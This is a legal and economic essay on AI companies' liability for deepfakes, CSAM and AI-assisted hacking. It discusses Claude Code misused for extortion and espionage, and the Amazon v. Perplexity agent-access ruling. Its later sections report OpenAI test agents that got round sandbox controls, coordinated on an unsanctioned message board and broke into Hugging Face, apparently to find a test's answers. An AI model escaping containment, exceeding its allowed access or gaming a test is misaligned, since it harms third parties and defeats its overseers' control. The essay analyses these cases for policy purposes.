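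American courts would probably require a provider to know something more specific than that some user is practically certain to make illegal content. A prosecutor could argue that practical certainty is knowledge, but that argument would make criminals of many ordinary businesses. A large car maker can be just as certain that some customer will use one of its cars to kill someone, and nobody thinks that makes it a murderer. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a civil claim that Twitter and other companies had aided a terrorist attack. The companies allegedly knew that Islamic State was using their services, but a victim's family had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack.

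A company that learns its guardrails sometimes fail, and keeps offering the system, has probably not committed a CSAM offence on that ground alone. The answer could be different if the warning concerned a particular user. Suppose a safety employee reports that one account keeps obtaining sexual pictures of the same child, and a manager leaves the account open to keep the subscription. A prosecutor could then argue that the company knew what it was producing for that customer and chose to continue.

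A company also cannot always protect itself by refusing to look. American courts treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge when someone believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A company that orders staff not to open flagged pictures might meet that test, but one whose team is merely slow to review them would not.

A company's failure to report is easier to prove. An online service that actually knows of apparent CSAM must report it to the American clearing house, and the largest services can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure. The law does not require them to search for CSAM, so a company that searches less will have less to report.

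No American prosecutor is known to have charged an AI company over CSAM that a user generated. The people under arrest are users.

### Would criminal risk stop research and open release?

Insurance can cover damages a company owes but not a researcher's prison sentence, so even a small risk of prosecution might deter a university lab from publishing a model, particularly when testing it for CSAM may itself be illegal.

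Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that German law might unintentionally criminalise the sharing of open weights. On their reading, safeguards must be state of the art when the user downloads the model, not when the researcher publishes it. A lab might put a model with excellent safeguards in a permanent archive in 2026. By 2030 those safeguards could be badly out of date, and the lab might have no way to update or remove the file.

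The main reply is that the law punishes intent. A researcher who cleaned the training data, tested the model as far as the law allows and fixed what she found has good evidence that she did not accept the risk. The defendants in Shanghai and Yuyao did nearly the opposite. The intent requirement should protect most researchers from conviction, but may not protect them from an investigation or from a judge who infers intent too readily.

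In 1998, a Munich court gave the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers could reach CSAM through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction almost 18 months later. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, German internet providers did not have legal certainty until a new law in 2007.

The South China Morning Post reports that some Chinese developers responded to the Alien Chat arrests by lengthening their lists of sensitive words, upgrading their firewalls and inviting users to test the filters. A criminal law on obscene output is supposed to bring about some of these changes. But a longer list of sensitive words will also block more lawful conversations, and a developer who fears prison has little reason to shorten it.

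Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by specifying which precautions are enough before release. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest releasing realistic image models in stages, testing them rigorously, and using archives that can withdraw a dangerous file. They say lawmakers might also want to impose an explicit duty to prevent CSAM. A clear duty could be easier for a small lab to handle than the present law, under which a court would decide years later what the lab had been willing to accept.

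## Does the answer change when a model helps with hacking?

The same hacking advice can help a hospital technician or a blackmailer, and any crime happens later, on someone else's computer. A victim who sues therefore has to connect the model's answer to a break-in the AI company may never have seen.

Older laws on hacking tools fit chatbots badly. In Britain, it is an offence to supply such a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, but an AI company can honestly believe that most people who ask about a security flaw want to fix it.

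### When is an answer a defect?

A missing filter is harder to call a defect in a hacking case than in a nudification case, because defenders often need working attack code to test whether a fix works.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people ask a model for code that exploits the same flaw. Of these, 990 are defenders, and the code saves each of them $500 of work. The other ten are attackers, and each does $20,000 more damage than he could have without it. Answering everyone saves $495,000 and causes $200,000 of extra damage, so a court would struggle to call the answer a defect. If each attacker could do an extra $100,000 of damage, the total would be $1 million and the model ought to refuse. The code is identical in both cases, but the result depends on what the attackers could already do without the model, so the victim would need evidence about that too.

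The user's purpose is easier to see when the model does the hacking itself. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, handles the target's address, the commands and sometimes the stolen files. A victim would therefore often have a stronger argument that the company should have noticed the operation than that the model should have refused one request.

A lawful hacking job can look like a crime. Companies hire testers to break into their systems, and a good tester goes as far as a thief would. The difference is that the owner has given permission, which can't be determined from the request alone, just as consent can't be determined from a request for a nude picture.

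### Two break-ins with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published reports on criminals and spies who used them. In August 2025 it described an extortionist who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The extortionist threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect similar activity and gave technical details to the authorities.

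The second report, from November 2025, concerned a group that used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. It noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and contacting the authorities. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

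These are the company's own accounts, and security researchers complained that the second gave too little technical detail for them to check it. But the accounts make it hard for any large AI company to argue that it could not foresee this kind of misuse. Foreseeing a particular victim is harder. Anyone with a computer on the internet is a possible target, and courts are wary of imposing a duty owed to everyone.

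Causation would probably differ between the two cases. A lone extortionist might never have managed 17 break-ins without an agent, so his victims could argue that Claude made the difference. A state group has its own skilled hackers, so Anthropic could argue that they would have got in anyway, only later. The estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work doesn't show whether the intrusion would have failed without it.

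The victim of a hack may share the blame, unlike a woman whose photograph is used in a deepfake. Suppose a company loses $2 million in a hack after ignoring a security update for a year, and a California jury assigns 60% of the fault to the hacker, 25% to the victim and 15% to the AI company. The victim could not recover its own 25%. But California defendants can each owe all of the remaining economic loss, so if the hacker had vanished, the AI company could owe $1.5 million despite bearing only 15% of the fault. This rule is a greater risk to the AI company in a hacking case than in a case about distress over a deepfake, because most losses from hacking are economic.

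The company being sued has a strong defence before the case gets that far. California courts usually refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's highest court applied that rule to businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. A hacked company would have to convince a court that an exception applies or that ruined data counts as damaged property.

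There are no reports of a victim suing Anthropic over either campaign or of a prosecutor charging it. Anthropic did not publish the victims' names, and hacked companies often prefer to keep quiet. Some victims also learned of the danger from Anthropic's warnings. If those warnings led to lawsuits, other AI companies might be less willing to warn victims.

### Identity checks and staged access

Experts have bypassed the cyber guardrails of recent models within hours, so a careful company can't rely on filters alone. It can also check who its users are.

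In the first example above, refusing everyone would have cost defenders $495,000 and prevented $200,000 of damage. Suppose the company checks identities instead. The check takes $50 of each defender's time, drives away one defender in ten and stops eight of the ten attackers. The 891 defenders who complete it lose $44,550 between them and the 99 who give up lose $49,500, for a total of $94,050. The eight attackers would have done $160,000 of damage, so the check is worth having even though refusing everyone was not.

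That total doesn't show how unevenly the burden falls. An employee of a large security firm can get a letter from her manager, but a student who looks for flaws in the evenings can't, and someone studying the spyware her own government uses may have good reason not to give her name. The volunteers who maintain much of the software the internet depends on are the most likely to give up. A state group can pass the check by stealing an identity or setting up a front company. The check works best against casual criminals, but they might switch to an open-weight model that has no such check. When users reach a model through an outside app, the model's developer may know them only by an optional code.

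Under staged access, a company gives a new model first to the people who maintain widely used software, then to other professionals, then to everyone. This gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have the same help. The benefit depends on how soon a rival releases an equally capable model and how fast hospitals and small firms install the repairs. Staged access also lets the AI company decide who counts as a defender.

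A less restrictive arrangement would let anyone use the model for explanations and repair work, but require proof of identity and permission before an agent attacks a live system. Independent researchers would keep most of what they need, and genuine testers should already have permission when the company asks for it. These checks wouldn't stop a determined state, but negligence law requires only reasonable care.

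### Who gains access when an agent does the work?

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes whoever intentionally gains access to a computer without authorisation. It also lets victims sue over certain losses, but not over negligently designed software. A hacked company therefore can't sue an AI company under the CFAA for weak guardrails. It would have to show that the AI company itself gained access.

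In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company, the Ninth Circuit considered who gains access through an agent. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon had told Perplexity it would not authorise such products, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, which the Ninth Circuit lifted on 4 August.

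The judges reasoned that "whoever" in the Act means a person, which includes a company. The assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). So a person must have gained access to Amazon's computers, and on these facts that person was the customer.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court reached that answer by looking at how the assistant worked. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the customer's computer carries them out on Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. In an older case, by contrast, the company Power Ventures used its own systems to send messages through Facebook.

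The law firm Shumaker notes that the judges set no universal rule for attributing an agent's actions. More control by the company, or direct contact between its servers and the target, might have changed the result. The court also left open tort claims, such as negligence, and decided only whether Amazon was likely to win.

| How the agent works | Who probably gains access | What a court would still have to decide |
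|---|---|---|
| It runs on the user's computer, with instructions from the AI company's servers | The user | How much control by the company would change the answer |
| It runs on the company's servers and contacts the target directly, at a user's request | The user, the company or both | Whether the company intended the access |
| It breaks out of the company's own test, with no outside user | The company, if anyone | Whether anyone there intended it |

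The first row describes many programming agents. If a criminal uses one to hack a hospital, the ruling suggests that he is the person who broke in, and that is surely right.

The decision is less reassuring for honest customers. The judges interpreted the Act narrowly partly because they worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent. But in comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves those users, now that the court has identified them as the people with access. He also thinks it invites courts to look for an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the software company becomes responsible. The digital-rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity in court, said the decision was right about both the law and the technology.

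### The break-in at Hugging Face

There was no customer to identify in July 2026, because OpenAI was itself testing how well its models could hack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That is reasonable in such a test, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses to try. But the sandbox, the closed environment in which the models ran, then had to prevent harm that the guardrails would normally prevent.

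The models got round the sandbox controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report, broke into parts of the company's own research systems. They also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had reached five customer datasets.

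OpenAI had trained the models, set them the task and run them on its own computers, so it was both the developer and the user. It can't blame a stranger's prompt, as xAI does with Grok. The purpose of the models' work was also clear, because OpenAI had chosen it.

Even so, the federal hacking law may not apply. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, OpenAI looks like the party that gained access, but the law also requires intent. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that nobody at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would need evidence that someone knew the agents had escaped and let them continue. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs of escape. The difference matters because deliberately ignoring a sign could come close to knowledge, while missing one is carelessness.

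The White House had ordered prosecutors in June to give priority to people "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for an unlawful purpose. According to the legal news site Above the Law, which quotes the order, OpenAI and its staff still have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible. No charges had been reported by early December. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue, but he has said he fears attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable.

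### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant watch, but learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

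California is using two old laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other concerns public nuisances, meaning interference with rights a community shares. The state's newer AI safety law did not cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One reason is probably that the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen that law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

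The nuisance claim has some precedent. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could answer that it has since repaired its test environment, and that an attack on one company doesn't injure the whole community. The state would reply that this happened more than once. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it lists foreign government databases of health information among the systems the agents reached.

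Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. That gap looks bad for a company that promised openness, though it might be innocent if OpenAI discovered the other incidents later or considered them minor. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that subpoenas produced little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

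Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the business-practices law. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger sum. He also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and an order to change how OpenAI works. The order would probably matter more to other internet users than the money would.

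OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found. He said "We take misalignment seriously" and listed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

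OpenAI was not alone. Anthropic has disclosed that its models broke into three companies' systems, and Meta has disclosed that one of its models hacked another company during a test. Meta blamed an outside evaluator, Irregular, for mistakenly giving the model internet access, so responsibility for that incident might fall on both companies. These incidents suggest that such models are difficult to contain. But the more widely the industry understood the problem before July, the easier it is for California to argue that OpenAI should have expected it.

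### "The AI did it"

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system acted on its own in causing the plaintiff's alleged harm. So if a shop's AI purchasing agent broke into a supplier's database, neither the shop nor the agent's developer could use that defense.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the rule as narrow but targeted. It does not make companies liable for everything their systems do. A defendant can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, or show that someone else was at fault. If one of the extortionist's victims sued Anthropic, the company could still argue that the extortionist was at fault.

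A suit over Hugging Face would involve no such person. OpenAI couldn't argue that the agents carried out the attack rather than the company, but it could argue that no careful laboratory would have predicted what they did. The two arguments can sound very similar in court, and a judge may have to decide which one a witness is making. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could dispute whether it applies when the state sues over a danger to the public. OpenAI's published response to Bonta does not rely on the agents' autonomy.

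The range of risks a careful laboratory would foresee is also changing. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya expects that the next organisation in this position will find it harder to claim ignorance.

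## Which division of liability would prevent the most harm?

The company that foresees a danger may not be the one best placed to prevent it, so economists who study liability ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Making that party liable gives it a reason to take the precaution, and nobody else needs to duplicate the effort. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who developed the idea around 1970, called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". The precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than the expected harm it avoids, as in Learned Hand's formula.

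### One developer and twenty apps

Suppose a developer rents its image model to 20 apps, whose users make fake nudes that cause $10 million of expected harm a year. The developer could prevent 80% of the harm by fixing the model for $2 million, which includes the value of any lawful pictures the model would then refuse to make. Each app could instead build its own filter for $500,000. The 20 filters would cost a total of $10 million and prevent only 60% of the harm, because the app companies don't know the model as well as its developer does. These figures, like those in the later examples, are invented.

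| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| The developer | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| The 20 apps | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| All of them | $12 million | $0.8 million | $12.8 million |

The last row assumes that the filters would stop 60% of whatever got past the developer's fix. That fix costs the developer $2 million and prevents $8 million of harm. The apps' filters would cost more than they saved even if the developer did nothing, because the apps would spend $10 million to prevent $6 million of harm.

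If only the apps are liable, and they must pay for all the harm, each expects to owe $500,000 a year. A filter costs the same amount and would reduce the bill by only $300,000, so each app pays the damages and leaves the filter out. If the apps were liable only for carelessness, they would owe nothing, because leaving out a filter that costs more than it saves isn't careless. Either way, the full $10 million of harm continues.

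The apps could instead pay the developer $100,000 each to fix the model, and each would save $400,000 in expected damages. Two large apps might well make such a deal. With 20, each app has a reason to let the other 19 pay, since the fix improves the model for all of them. A small app that would go bankrupt before paying $500,000 also has little reason to contribute. Making the developer liable in the first place is simpler.

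A man who wants a fake nude of his neighbour could prevent the harm more easily than any company, by leaving her photograph alone. But liability may do little to deter him. If one offender in 200 has to pay damages, and he has only $5,000, the expected cost of making the picture is $25. The threat of prison adds to that, but he may discount it too because he thinks he is unlikely to be caught. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a version of the test that allows for this problem. Under their version, liability falls on whoever is in the best position to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and then act on the result. For a hosted model that is usually the developer, although the user is still the most blameworthy and should be punished.

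### When anyone can download the model

The answer changes if the developer has published the weights and one purpose-built nudifier app causes nearly all of the $10 million of harm. The developer's fix still costs $2 million, but the app's operator can undo it in an afternoon, so the fix now prevents only 5% of the harm, or $500,000. The operator could prevent 90%, or $9 million, by switching off the feature. Suppose this would cost it $1 million in sales. (A court probably shouldn't count income from illegal pictures as a cost.) The operator is now a much better target for liability, and the rule on component parts would often lead to the same result.

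Some of its customers would go to another app. If half of the harm moved with them, switching off the feature would prevent $4.5 million of harm, still a good return on $1 million.

The developer should not automatically escape liability, though. If it could have removed nude pictures from the training data for $2 million, and the operator could not easily have restored the model's ability to generate nudity, this might have prevented 40% of the harm. A $2 million precaution that avoids $4 million of harm is worth taking even if another party could prevent more.

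If the courts cannot reach the operator, legal measures against the app stores, hosting companies and payment firms that keep the app in business may prevent more harm.

### Four ways to divide liability

The cheapest-preventer test identifies who should be liable, but a liability rule must also specify when that party pays. The table compares four rules for a hosted image generator, the last of which is joint and several liability.

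| Who pays | Deterrence | Compensation | Lawful use blocked | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Weak if users are hard to catch; companies have no legal reason to act | Often nothing | Least | Safe from claims |
| Careless companies as well as users | Good for precautions that a court can assess | Only if the victim proves that a company missed a reasonable precaution | Some | Protected if careful, though a defence is expensive |
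| Companies, for every failure | Strongest | Best, as long as the company is solvent | Most | May need insurance or have to close |
| Any careless party, for the whole loss | Strong even if a jury mostly blames the user | Good if one careless party has money | Some, perhaps more than under ordinary negligence | A small share of the fault could bankrupt them |

In the first example, the developer would fix its model under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the victims would bear the remaining $2 million of harm because the developer has been careful, whereas under strict liability the developer would bear it and could spread the cost among its customers.

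Strict liability also makes a company consider whether to offer a feature at all. If a "spicy" mode is worth $1.5 million a year to its lawful users but still causes $2 million of harm after every sensible precaution, it would be better to withdraw it. Negligence law might never lead the company to do so, since it has taken all reasonable care. But strict liability can also remove products that are worth more than the harm they cause. A free model might be worth $20 million a year to hospitals and film-makers while earning its developer nothing. If the developer had to pay for $2 million of unavoidable harm, it would stop releasing the model.

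Strict liability can also lead a company to block too much lawful use. Suppose a stricter filter would prevent another $100,000 of harm but block lawful edits worth $300,000 to users, and the company would lose only $50,000 in revenue. Under strict liability, the company tightens the filter because it avoids $100,000 in liability and loses $50,000 in revenue. Under negligence, a court should find that the stricter filter isn't justified, because the lawful edits it blocks are worth more than the harm it prevents. Negligence has a smaller advantage in practice, because a company that doesn't trust a jury to make this comparison well may tighten the filter anyway.

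How liability is shared matters a great deal. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* applies the main American rules to a $100,000 loss for which the user is 70% at fault, the company 20% and the victim 10%. The user has no money. If each defendant pays only its own share, the victim gets $20,000. Under joint and several liability she gets $90,000, all from the company. In the few states where any fault by the victim defeats her claim, she gets nothing.

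As a compromise, some courts and statutes divide the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The company would then pay two-thirds of the loss, about $66,667. The victim of a fake nude has usually done nothing wrong, so in her case this rule would also make a solvent, careless company pay for everything.

Proportional shares can also remove the developer's reason to act. In the first example, the developer would spend $2 million on the fix to avoid liability for $10 million of harm. But if juries assigned it only 10% of the fault, it would expect to pay $1 million, so leaving the model alone would be cheaper. The fix saves the developer money only if its share is more than 20%. Joint and several liability avoids this problem because the developer has to plan to pay the full $10 million whenever the user can't pay.

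### How jurors divide the blame

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment on how juries might set those percentages. The participants were 199 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All were fluent in English and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each person judged two of four stories in which a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system and the company that had built and deployed it.

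In one story, a fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a stranger used a recording to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. In another, a man with a kidney condition followed a friend's AI diet plan and fasting advice. In the third, an editor uploaded an unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduced parts of it for other users. In the last, an AI agent deleted a neighbour's business records from a shared server. None of the stories involved illegal images or failed guardrails, and nobody who was sued had intended the loss.

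The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In the third round, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed them the result as they typed. The researchers randomly assigned some participants a rule with a threshold, such as one that makes a defendant with 51% of the fault liable for everything.

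In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. They gave 97 verdicts that assigned the system some of the fault. In 71 of these (73%), part of that blame later moved to the victim, the user or both instead of going entirely to the company. Blame that moves to the victim reduces her compensation, and a user who takes on more of the blame may be unable to pay.

For example, three participants who judged the novel story each began by giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, the first participant moved its 15% to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. The second increased the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. If damages were $100,000, each defendant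 paid only its own share and the user had no money, the victim would get $55,000 under the first participant's division and $30,000 under the third's.

The 73% figure depends on the view that a company should take all of its system's blame. People who only scale up the other shares, as the second juror did, have not really turned against the victim. When the researchers allowed for this, the figure fell to 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. About a quarter of the 97 verdicts also came from the kidnapping and diet stories, which the researchers wrote so that the company did not contribute to the harm. In those stories, moving the blame to someone else seems reasonable.

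Knowing the legal consequences rarely changed a verdict. Only 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%) crossed the threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among people who had not been told of a threshold. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it would owe the entire sum, and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the story did not say. Across all the rules, verdicts shifted towards the victim by an average of 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 7.6.

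The researchers think this supports their proposal of joint and several liability, because such a rule seems unlikely to tempt many jurors to invent fault. They concede that it might slow small developers. It also wouldn't help when jurors shift blame only to the victim, as they did in 23 of the 97 verdicts.

Real juries hear lawyers and witnesses, argue with each other and include people without degrees. Every victim in the four stories also contributed to the loss, whereas a woman whose classmate alters her photograph does not. Because the classmate acts deliberately, jurors might assign him nearly all the blame, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would assign to a company that had no filter. If they assigned it 5%, proportional shares would do little to make the company add one.

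### Should victims sue the manufacturer?

*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) makes the fullest case for suing the companies that build the generators. It argues that the two older approaches to sexual deepfakes have failed. Suing the users fails because there are too many of them, most are anonymous, some are abroad, and the teenagers among them have no money. Suing the platforms that host the pictures fails because of Section 230.

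Their alternative is ordinary product liability. Under the usual test for a design defect, a product is defective if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would apply this to any generator that lets people make sexual deepfakes of real individuals instantly and anonymously. To avoid liability, a company would build in two kinds of protection:

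- **Traceability.** The company can trace a sexual deepfake to the person who made it, for example through a hidden watermark and a registered account. The video company Synthesia already keeps a record of every video that its customers make.
- **Nonidentifiability.** The system does not put recognisable people into sexual pictures. One way to achieve this is to let users describe such a picture in words but not upload a photograph as its starting point.

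An image generator that only makes avocado-shaped armchairs would need neither safeguard. A company that implemented the safeguards properly would not be liable, even if someone bypassed them and harmed another person.

Some supporters of company liability expect companies to object that a third party made the illegal image. They compare the company to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground, who can be liable even though a child pulls the trigger. The comparison works for a generator with no safeguards, but it is weaker for a general image tool, which has many more good uses than a gun in a playground.

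Their answer on emotional harm is more original. Courts restrict claims for distress partly because one accident can upset an unlimited number of people. A deepfake has a definite victim, the person in the picture, so courts could allow that person's claim without allowing claims from everyone else who found it upsetting. This seems right, although courts also restrict such claims because distress is hard to measure.

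If damages for distress are too small or too hard to establish, a victim could ask for the company's profits instead. Suppose a company saved $2 million by leaving out a safeguard and made $30 million from its image generator. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues describe two measures, under which the company would hand over either the $2 million or all $30 million. If it owed only the $2 million it should have spent anyway, a company that might never be sued could still gamble on leaving the safeguard out. Having to hand over all $30 million would deter almost any company, but that sum includes money earned from innocent pictures, and it is unclear how thousands of victims would divide it.

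Determined users will still remove watermarks and get round the filters. The proposal allows for this and relies on "friction", the idea that a small obstacle stops casual users, such as a bored fifteen-year-old. The evidence from Grok partly supports this. The number of pictures dropped sharply when xAI restricted @Grok, so obstacles do work. But traceability evidently did not deter the many users who had made their requests in public, under account names that xAI could look up, so blocking the pictures seems much more useful than tracing them.

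Tracing has other drawbacks. It requires companies to keep records of who made which sexual picture, a database that thieves would want to steal. It also helps mainly by making users easier to find, and many of them still could not pay damages.

The proposal is weakest on open models. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet its duty by releasing the model under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards. In the open-weights example above, such a licence would prevent almost no harm, because the app's operator would ignore it. Their other suggestion, holding whoever removed the safeguards liable, is better if a court can reach that person.

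They also assume that Section 230 does not protect the makers of generators, although that is still an open question. Even the promised protection for careful companies is uncertain, because judges and juries decide design-defect cases one at a time. A jury in Oregon need not accept what satisfied a judge in California, so only a statute could reliably protect companies.

### What should testing count for?

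Companies want courts to give them credit for their safety work, and in one early case a court did. Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme. On 19 May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court found that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings. It also found that OpenAI had not been negligent, because it had made extensive efforts to reduce such errors.

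The reasoning about warnings doesn't apply to sexual images, which humiliate the victim even when labeled. The reasoning about effort applies better. A company that tested its image generator and fixed the gaps it found has good evidence of care, provided that work addressed the danger that injured the plaintiff.

Quinn Emanuel expect many of the coming cases to depend on records of how companies design, train and deploy their systems. Courts could treat a company's tests as evidence and weigh them against everything else, or the law could go as far as a safe harbour that protects any company that meets a published standard.

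A safe harbour appeals to small developers, who can find out in advance what they must do and what it will cost. It also limits overblocking, because a company that has met the standard need not refuse every doubtful request. But companies may do no more than the standard requires. Suppose it requires the $2 million fix from the first example, which leaves $2 million of harm. A year later, someone invents a $200,000 filter that would prevent $1 million of that harm. A company inside the safe harbour has no legal reason to buy it. Companies may also train their models to pass the published test.

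Lawmakers could reduce both problems by having the protection expire each year, keeping part of the test secret and denying protection for any failure that a company knew about and left unfixed. That last condition, however, gives companies a reason not to look for failures, because they would lose protection for any they found and didn't fix.

Consider a developer that thinks there is a one in four chance that its model has the $10 million gap. A $100,000 test would certainly find it. If the developer tests, it pays for the test and has a one in four chance of needing the $2 million fix, for an expected cost of $600,000. If it doesn't test, there is no record of a known failure, and victims can prove carelessness for only 20% of the harm. The developer would then owe $2 million if the gap exists, for an expected cost of $500,000. It therefore expects to save $100,000 by not testing, even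 though testing would avoid $2 million of expected harm to others.

One remedy is to judge the developer by what a competent test would have found, so that it no longer benefits from not knowing. If victims could recover for 60% of the harm on that basis, not testing would cost the developer an expected $1.5 million. Strict liability has a similar effect, because victims don't have to prove what the developer knew.

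Another remedy is to keep some test records out of court. American law already does this for certain hospital reports of medical errors, so that staff will report them. Excluding all test records would go too far, because a memo in which a manager rejects a cheap fix may be the victim's best evidence. A fairer rule would exclude records of failures that the company found and promptly repaired, but allow records of those it found and did nothing about.

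### Where the American bills stand

The most detailed proposal for suing AI companies is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue over them in federal court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* presents the bill as a way to hold the companies accountable while they continue to innovate.

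The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) combines several of the rules discussed above. A developer would be liable for careless design, and strictly liable if its system was unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way. A plaintiff alleging defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

The bill would produce sensible results in both worked examples. If 20 apps used a hosted model with a gap in its guardrails, a court would dismiss an app's operator from the case as long as the developer was present and could pay, and the operator had not substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. An operator that had substantially modified the model to undress people would be liable as if it were the developer. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm that the modification alone had caused.

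An app company would also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. No matching rule makes a developer liable in place of a missing app company, though the Tennessee teenagers might need one. The clause on shared fault is confusing because it makes each company jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", whereas joint liability normally means that each owes the whole.

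The bill offers no safe harbour for testing. A system that broke a safety rule would count as defective for the risks the rule covers, while compliance would only be evidence in the company's favour. For failures to warn, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, so failing to look for the risk would be a poor defence. The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit a company's liability.

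The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, so it could cover the Grok images of last winter. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this raises questions of due process and fairness. This part of the bill would compensate past victims, but it can't prevent harm that has already happened.

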